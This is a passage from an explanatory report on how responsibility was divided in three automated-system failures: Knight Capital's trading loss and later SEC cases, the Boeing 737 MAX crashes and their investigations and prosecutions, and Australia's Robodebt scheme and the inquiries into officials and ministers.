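Of the individuals involved, the chief executive came closest to being criticized personally. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC counted this as a violation by the firm, but accepted that he hadn't noticed the drafting error and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees who shared that belief had signed a supporting report with a similar error.

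The controls didn't comply, so a correctly worded certificate would have been untrue. The wording matters less than whether the chief executive had good grounds for his belief. He knew before signing that staff were still revising the description of the firm's controls, and the SEC didn't address whether this should have made him hesitate.

### What a case against the firm can miss

The SEC described the technician's mistake in one sentence and then turned to the lack of a second reviewer. The technician would have been easy to blame, since the mistake was simple and came near the end of the sequence, but the SEC's emphasis seems fair. Anyone who installs software on many servers will eventually miss one, and a firm that can lose $460 million as a result needs safeguards beyond the technician's own care.

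The same approach leaves the decisions of senior people vague. In nearly every finding, the SEC named the actor as "Knight", including when it described the choice to leave Power Peg on the servers and the overly narrow response to the October 2011 loss. It didn't identify who made those decisions, or establish whether anyone had asked for better controls on the router and been refused. It stressed that brokers must spend enough on technology and supervision, but made no finding about what Knight had spent. The company would have paid the penalty whether its managers had been unlucky, careless or reckless.

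The SEC could have charged individuals under this rule, as it did in another case the following year. In June 2014 the SEC (2014) charged Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker that let thousands of overseas traders reach US markets without proper checks, and two of its executives, Jeffrey Bell and Christina Fillhart. The allegations against the executives didn't depend on dishonesty. The SEC alleged that Bell "should have known" that the firm's controls fell short, and that Fillhart did too little when exchanges asked her about possible violations.

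When the case settled that November, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million, according to the SEC (2014). The two executives neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid just over $85,000 between them. The SEC could have applied the same standard to Knight's managers. It may have done so and found too little evidence, but an order against the firm alone doesn't show whether that happened.

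### How regulators have used the rule since

Later cases mostly followed the Knight pattern. The SEC (2015) fined Goldman Sachs $7 million after a configuration error sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to the exchanges. That day an employee had lifted several automatic blocks that shut off orders when too many went out at once. The SEC charged only the firm and found that staff responsible for the blocks didn't fully understand its policies on them. An investigator would need to know that before blaming the employee, as with the manager in the payment case.

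A firm can also set a limit so high that it does almost nothing. In *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the SEC described a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, then the largest SEC penalty under the rule. Reuters' *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges* reports that the broker Liquidnet agreed to pay that amount in January 2025, partly because it had set customers' credit limits at $1 billion by default.

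Exchanges also enforce the rule, often with much smaller fines. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a case that closely resembles Knight's. In January 2023, a coding error let an order skip a check on its size, and a stock fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. Nasdaq fined the broker $70,000. The firm had already paid $125,000 over a similar incident in 2022.

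Small fines may not be enough to make firms fix their controls. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 in 2026 for controls that had been inadequate from November 2021 to April 2026. Cowen, a broker that later merged into TD Securities, ran the controls for much of that period. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* doesn't name the firm but appears to describe the same settlement. It reports that the predecessor firm told regulators in 2023 that it had fixed the faults or was fixing them, but then failed to do so. If someone knew that statement was false, that person committed misconduct, but a fine on the successor company doesn't establish whether anyone knew.

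The SEC has since shifted its priorities toward individuals. In May 2026 they were fraud, insider trading, market manipulation and advisers' misuse of client assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup May 2026* (2026). GRIP's *Enforcement Watch* (2026) described a shift toward cases with actual harm and "individual bad actors". The agency still brings some cases over systems alone. In September 2026 it fined the broker OTC Link $575,000 under Regulation SCI, a separate rule on market technology, according to *SEC Censures OTC Link LLC Over Repeated Regulation SCI Failures* (2026). Knight's case involved very large harm, but it would fit the new priorities only in part because the SEC never identified a bad actor.

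## How was responsibility for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes divided among software, pilots, maintenance and management?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both aircraft, a false sensor reading triggered a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Unlike Knight Capital, which had no working safeguard against a runaway router, Boeing believed it had a safeguard against an MCAS malfunction, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

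Safety investigators from several countries, a committee of the US Congress, federal prosecutors and the SEC examined the crashes. They largely agreed about the software but disagreed about the pilots and about how far up Boeing's hierarchy the blame should go.

### What MCAS was for and why it repeated

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing responded by changing the aircraft's shape and adding MCAS.

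MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by setting the stabiliser's angle so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. When the measured angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

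This makes sense when the sensor works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle and MCAS stops. A faulty sensor can keep showing a high angle however far the nose drops, so a pilot's correction delays MCAS by only five seconds. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

In both crashes, MCAS followed Boeing's detailed specification for when to move the stabiliser, how fast and for how long, and when to start again. The specification was unsafe because it let one faulty sensor trigger these movements. Boeing already had a safer design in its Air Force tanker, whose version of MCAS compared two sensors.

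*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, nevertheless has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". The heading refers to broader requirements, such as one that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Boeing had set a sensible goal and then written detailed rules that conflicted with it when a sensor failed. An investigator who compared the code only with the detailed rules would have found nothing wrong.

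### Two crashes and a flight that landed

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS lowered the nose several times. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They trimmed by hand and landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain logged some of the warnings but didn't mention the switches.

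The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, operating Lion Air flight 610. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until near the end, when their corrections became too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX as safe, issued an emergency order but allowed the plane to keep flying. It told pilots what a false reading could do and instructed them to set the switches to cutout and leave them there.

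On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was still set to push the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. Based on the flight data, they seem to have turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact and briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

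### Nine factors in the Indonesian report

Indonesia's accident investigators, known as the KNKT, published their final report on Lion Air 610 in October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors:

| Area | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Design | MCAS relied on a single sensor. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on this aircraft. |
| Certification | Boeing and the FAA made wrong assumptions about how crews would respond. Relying on those assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit warnings, they accepted the single sensor. Manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS. |
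| Maintenance | A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. Investigators couldn't establish that the mechanic had tested it properly after fitting it. |
| Crew | The previous crew's log entry left out important facts. The accident crew couldn't manage the repeated MCAS activations, the alerts and the radio calls, partly because of weaknesses that had already appeared in training. |

According to World of Aviation, the KNKT defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This definition is looser than the but-for test because removing the factor need not have prevented the accident. Investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent.

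A correct sensor reading would not have triggered MCAS that morning. With a fuller log entry, the aircraft might have stayed on the ground, or the next crew might have known which switches to use. It is less clear that the missing alert would have made a difference. The pilots already had more warnings than they could handle, so the alert would probably have been most useful to the mechanics the night before.

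Five of the nine factors concern design and certification, but the factors overlap, so counting them doesn't measure Boeing and the FAA's share of responsibility. Boeing could justify using a single sensor only because it expected pilots to respond quickly, so a better assumption about pilots would probably have removed two or three factors at once.

The investigators didn't rank the nine factors, but their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, came close when he said, according to The Phnom Penh Post, "Everything points back to the manufacturer". Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, likewise described Boeing as the catalyst but noted that the disaster also needed the other factors. Boeing (2019) commended the investigators' work and didn't dispute their list.

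Some of the maintenance evidence may indicate misconduct. The mechanic supplied photographs as a record of the work on the sensor, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. If the mechanic knew this, supplying them was dishonest. The KNKT rejected the photographs as evidence and left the question of blame to others, as safety investigators do. On the day the KNKT report came out, the FAA revoked the repair certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. The FAA said Xtra had failed for years to complete and keep required repair records.

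### When the pilot is the safeguard

Aircraft makers rate possible malfunctions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating requires stronger protection. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A catastrophic rating would have made MCAS's reliance on a single sensor very hard to justify, because FAA rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

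The rating depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve unexpected forces on the controls, and Boeing assumed a response time of about four seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 units on the pilots' trim scale in nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have stopped it at about 1.1 units, but after 10 seconds the full movement would already have occurred.

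Boeing had evidence that pilots could realistically take 10 seconds to respond. The House committee's staff found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the FAA.

Boeing's later simulator tests were too easy because they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would have set MCAS off. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier. A real sensor failure also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Several emergency procedures could seem to apply at once, and only one led to the cutout switches.

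In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond "did not adequately consider" the effect of so many warnings. It noted that the pilots on the two accident flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight had responded in different ways, none as Boeing had assumed. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the warnings included, and to require the same of other manufacturers.

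Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots as a safeguard, much as it might have relied on a second sensor. If ordinary pilots can't do what the analysis requires, the analysis is wrong and the apparent pilot error is a design error, although an exceptional pilot might have saved the aircraft. Even the crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot, and at one point they turned the stabilizer trim motor back on, which brought the problem back. Three flights are a small sample, though, and two of them were by the same airline.

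Boeing could argue that it followed FAA guidance and used the same assumptions on all its models, but that would only mean the FAA shares the fault. The guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly if, among other conditions, the warnings had been designed to minimise mistakes, and Boeing had never tested these warnings together.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the agency's report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots", according to Good Morning America's *NTSB report on Boeing Max 737 crashes urges certifiers to test*. The report therefore did not clear the pilots, and the agency's criticism of the Ethiopian crew three years later is consistent with it.

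### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause, and all the contributing factors they listed also concerned MCAS. American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, objected. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments separately because the Ethiopians had left them out of the report.

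The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It also said the airline had failed to train pilots for an unexpected nose-down movement (WTOP, 2022).

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gave a detailed account of the crew's actions, much of it about the period before MCAS first activated:

- When the stick shaker started, the crew should have disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power. They left it on.
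- The captain tried to engage the autopilot, which the procedure forbade, and succeeded on the third attempt. The false sensor reading gave the autopilot a false minimum speed, so it put the aircraft into a descent to go faster. It disconnected after 33 seconds.
- The engines stayed at take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. Together with the poor trim, this eventually made the forces on the column and the manual trim wheel unmanageable.
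- MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain trimmed against it for only two seconds. A later correction of nine seconds cancelled the second MCAS movement but not the first. When the crew cut off the motor, the stabiliser was at 2.3 units.

Some of these problems also came from the sensor. The BEA attributed the autothrottle's failure to reduce power to the damaged sensor, which also caused the false minimum speed. But the pilots could still have pulled back the thrust levers without knowing anything about MCAS.

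The evidence about trim is weaker. Crews who later flew the scenario in a simulator found it instinctive to trim for as long as necessary, but they were taking part in an investigation and probably expected trouble in a way the crew of flight 302 had not.

The BEA criticised the Ethiopian report for not examining how training, experience and the airline's organisation had shaped the crew's behaviour. The first officer had only about 300 hours of total flying experience. After the Lion Air crash, the airline had sent pilots the new information about MCAS through Logipad, a document system that didn't let the airline check whether they had understood it.

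The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopians blamed production defects and said they had found no evidence of a bird strike. The BEA said that tests and modelling showed the only possible cause was an impact by a foreign object, most likely a bird. The sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in the result, had done the tests and modelling, although the American and French investigators accepted its finding. The cause matters for judging the manufacturer but hardly affects the case against MCAS, because an airliner should survive the failure of one sensor, whether from a bird strike or a defect.

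The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB both had interests of their own. The Ethiopian investigators belonged to the transport ministry of the government that owns the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of the country where the aircraft was built and certified. French investigators had less obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival is based in France, so their criticism of the crew is somewhat more credible.

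Outside experts also disagreed. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti accepted Boeing's responsibility but called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight, was anguished by the foreign agencies' objections. His concern has some basis, because pilots can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

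MCAS and the crew's response probably both contributed to the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, classes the accident under both aircraft operation and technical causes. If a better-prepared crew would have saved the aircraft, the crew's response was a but-for cause alongside MCAS.

### What Congress found at Boeing and the FAA

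The House committee asked how an aircraft with this design had entered service. Over 18 months its staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the September 2020 report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to read the report's harsher language cautiously, but much of its evidence came from Boeing and FAA records.

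The staff organised their findings around five themes, including production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment" (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training turned out to be necessary. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS out of manuals and training, an omission that was one of the KNKT's nine factors.

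The committee also found failures by senior engineers. According to a heading in the report, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS "Without Fully Understanding It". That looks more like fault than misconduct, because someone who doesn't understand a danger isn't knowingly hiding it. The broken sensor alert is more troubling. Boeing discovered in 2017 that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet, planned to fix it in a later software update, and didn't tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

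The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the agency's oversight as "grossly insufficient". After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Because both organisations knew of the danger by then, their decisions are harder to excuse than the original design.

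Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff thought two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules needed fixing. Compliance is a much weaker defence against a charge of poor engineering than against a charge of breaking a regulation, especially if the regulator approved a design without knowing everything the manufacturer knew.

### The case against Boeing

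The criminal case was much narrower. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. They allegedly concealed that Boeing had expanded MCAS in 2016 to operate at low speeds as well. Prosecutors brought no charge over the single sensor, the safety rating or the simulator tests.

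Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms for three years, and the company admitted responsibility for the two employees' acts. Boeing was fined nearly $250 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), and had to provide another $500 million for the victims' relatives, as well as compensation for airlines. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Four months earlier, the House committee had described concealment as part of the company's culture.

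These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the prosecutors described deliberate deception of one FAA group, while the committee's staff described many decisions to withhold information, some of which may not have been crimes.

The SEC brought a separate case about what Boeing told investors after the crashes. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. The SEC found that a November 2018 company statement, which Muilenburg had edited and approved, emphasised evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance and assured the public that the MAX was safe, although Boeing had already identified MCAS as a continuing safety problem. The SEC said Boeing and Muilenburg had been negligent, which falls short of deliberate fraud. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

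Relatives of the dead tried to reopen the criminal agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. The Justice Department had assumed that the relatives weren't legally "crime victims", a status that requires the crime to have directly and proximately caused their harm. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they were. He reasoned that without Boeing's deception, the FAA would have required more training and the pilots would have been able to save both aircraft.

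This finding treats the deception, rather than the software, as a but-for cause of the deaths. The judge made it in a dispute about victims' rights, without a criminal trial. The Fifth Circuit later gave an even shorter explanation in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), writing that the cause of the crashes was "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. That sentence omits the sensor, the repair shop and the design itself. The judges weren't trying to explain the accident, and they mentioned the one factor that connects it to the alleged crime.

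On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. A lawyer for the families wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its obligations. In May the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that summer, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing an independent monitor, and to the court's limited role in supervising the company.

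The department changed course in May 2025. It signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, with no guilty plea, and asked the court to dismiss the charge. It argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then face no further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. Fortune (2025) reported that he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but concluded that he couldn't block it merely because he disagreed.

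Some families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors hadn't violated the families' rights in reaching the 2025 deal, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court declined in May to rehear the case. The criminal case had lasted more than five years without a trial of the company.

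In a civil case in August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that his widow heard Boeing admit "100% responsibility" for the crash in open court. In September, payments were about to begin from a separate $444.5 million fund, about $1.3 million for each person killed in the two crashes, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

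Boeing's admission settled who would pay compensation. It doesn't contradict the American and French view that the pilots made mistakes, because a company can agree to pay in full for harm that others helped to cause.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors put only one individual on trial, Mark Forkner, who had been chief technical pilot for the 737 and dealt with the FAA about pilot training. In messages from November 2016, he described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he understood at that point that MCAS could operate at low speeds, and kept this from the FAA so that Boeing could sell the MAX without costly training.

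Forkner's defence argued that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change, and that he was a scapegoat. Judge O'Connor threw out two counts before the trial. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four, all for wire fraud.

The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to defraud Boeing's airline customers. It did not decide whether MCAS was dangerous, whether Boeing should have tested it with a failed sensor, or whether the company was guilty of the charge against it, which concerned deception of the FAA. Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show which defence argument they accepted or whether they thought Forkner had told the truth.

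The acquittal weakens part of the case against Boeing. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The charge against Boeing depended on the intent of two employees, and a jury had just rejected related charges against the more prominent one. Boeing had admitted the deception, but companies also make such admissions to avoid a trial. The Justice Department's later fear of losing in court was therefore reasonable, though it had chosen the narrow charge that depended so heavily on the two employees' intent.

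The findings about engineering and management don't depend on Forkner. He didn't choose to have MCAS rely on a single sensor, set the safety rating or leave the warnings out of the simulator tests. If he didn't know how MCAS had changed, that would point to another failure at Boeing, because the person responsible for explaining the aircraft to the FAA's training experts would have lacked essential information about it. The company could be at fault for that even if nobody had lied.

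## Why did the Robodebt inquiry look past the algorithm to officials and ministers?

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, and that many of them owed nothing. It also reports a link between the scheme and a number of suicides.

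The Robodebt program did the calculation that the Department of Human Services (DHS) wanted, with no malfunction comparable to the false sensor readings on the 737 MAX. The royal commission therefore concentrated on the people who had chosen this unlawful method and kept it for more than four years.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how DHS combined the two:

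1. It took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If they didn't show this, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a worker earns $26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and lives on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, which adds $13,000 of false earnings to the months on benefits. Under a simplified benefit rule that cuts the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, each payment then appears $450 too high. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a bill for $5,850, even though the worker owes nothing.

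The division and the yearly total are both correct, but averaging has moved half the worker's pay from months when it didn't affect any benefit to months when it did. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term work. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement with Robodebt's victims in 2021, wrote that this problem should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible.

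A gap between the average and the reported figure is a good reason to ask for payslips, but it doesn't prove a debt.

### What automation added

The Social Security Act required DHS to work out what people had earned in the relevant fortnights, and averaging didn't do that. The method would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had followed the same five steps by hand.

Before Robodebt automated the process, compliance officers usually contacted the person and looked for information from employers and others. Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) that officers had long used averaging "as a last resort" when this search failed. When people didn't respond, Robodebt averaged their income without an officer searching first.

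Recipients had to do the search themselves. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) notes that DHS left its compliance helpline number off the debt letter, didn't explain that people could ask for more time, and sent them to a hard-to-use online portal. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so someone contacted in late 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old.

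DHS relied on welfare recipients to catch its mistakes, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to catch an MCAS malfunction. The recipients had no training, and some had no internet access. Those who missed the letter or had lost their payslips could not provide the check DHS was relying on.

Automation also changed the scale of the scheme. An early brief to the minister projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about $1 billion. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes an effort to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. The Royal Commission called automation and the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm.

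That finding fits the ordinary meaning of a causal factor. Without automation, the method would still have been unlawful, but it would have reached far fewer people, and officers would have corrected some of the errors. The decision to automate was also a human one. According to the NACC, the scheme could achieve its projected savings only by automatically averaging income when people did not respond.

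### How the legal warning disappeared in 2015

DHS paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. In 2014 DSS obtained legal advice that using averages to calculate entitlements might not be consistent with the legislation.

The warning reached a minister on February 12, 2015, when DHS sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission read the brief as acknowledging that averaging would need new legislation and was likely to misstate people's actual fortnightly income. Eight days later, Morrison authorised DHS to develop the idea further with DSS.

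On March 25 a Cabinet committee approved the proposal as part of the budget. By then the document did not mention averaging. It stated that no change in the law was necessary and that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same.

The NACC traced part of this change to Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager. It found that on February 27 he told two DSS officials that the revised proposal wouldn't involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. He then deleted the reference to averaging from the document and added the sentence about income assessment. The NACC found this was serious corrupt conduct. It wasn't satisfied that he also meant to mislead Cabinet, because two colleagues may already have persuaded him that the plan was lawful without new legislation.

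This is clear misconduct, but how much of the later harm it caused is less certain. The NACC also found that by March 25 the two DSS officials knew the plan involved averaging after all, and had come to believe that it needed no new law. The lie may have mattered most in the weeks before then, when DSS might otherwise have insisted on proper legal advice.

The lack of competent independent advice looks like the stronger cause. The NACC judged that if anyone had sought it before the Cabinet committee met, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without legislation, if at all. It attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior, and his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. The branch hadn't properly involved the department's lawyers.

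### Three more years of warnings

By the end of 2016, newspapers and welfare advocates were attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly illegal. DHS paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry.

The Ombudsman asked DSS for any legal advice it had on averaging. DSS's first response, on February 23, left out the 2014 advice. After a second request, DSS sent that advice along with new advice from 2017, which the Royal Commission later called incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. DSS said the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal, but this was untrue.

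The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, in both responses. In 2015 she had believed DHS's assurances that it would not use averaging. When she learned otherwise, she could have told the Ombudsman how DHS had misled her department, but she defended the scheme instead.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The scheme then resumed and ran for another two and a half years. Wilson's deception may therefore have done more damage than Withnell's, though the Ombudsman had the 2014 advice by then and could have questioned DSS's explanation more closely. The Royal Commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

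A tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions gave further warnings. In several cases in 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. DHS didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and DHS kept using the method.

In 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of DHS, raised concerns about the scheme's legality with the department's chief counsel. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, stated that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. Later that month it conceded a Federal Court test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, so the court didn't have to examine who had known that the scheme was unlawful, or when.

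### What the Royal Commission could find

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She had to establish who created the scheme, how and why they did so, and how officials had handled concerns about it. A technical review of the program couldn't have answered those questions. The government produced more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

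This evidence changed assessments of how officials and ministers had behaved. In 2021 Murphy had found little to indicate that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. Two years later Holmes described "venality, incompetence and cowardice", as Lewis and Jones report in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

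Holmes's public report criticised several ministers by name. She found that Stuart Robert, the minister in charge when the scheme ended, had defended it with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert had told the inquiry that he had private doubts but that a Cabinet minister had to support government policy. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes Holmes's reply that nothing compels ministers to make statements they know are false.

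She also found that Alan Tudge, an earlier minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected the finding.

In a separate sealed chapter, Holmes referred people to other bodies for investigation, and asked the government to keep it secret so that it wouldn't prejudice later cases. Six of them went to the NACC, which reported in March 2026:

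| Person | Royal Commission's allegation | NACC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Helped write a Cabinet document that hid averaging | Corrupt conduct: misled DSS officials |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
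| Kathryn Campbell, head of DHS until 2017 | Helped mislead Cabinet, then hid the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

### The dispute over Morrison

Holmes reasoned that Morrison knew from the February brief that the plan depended on averaging and needed new legislation. Five weeks later he took a document to Cabinet stating, without explanation, that no new legislation was needed, and she thought he should have asked why this had changed.

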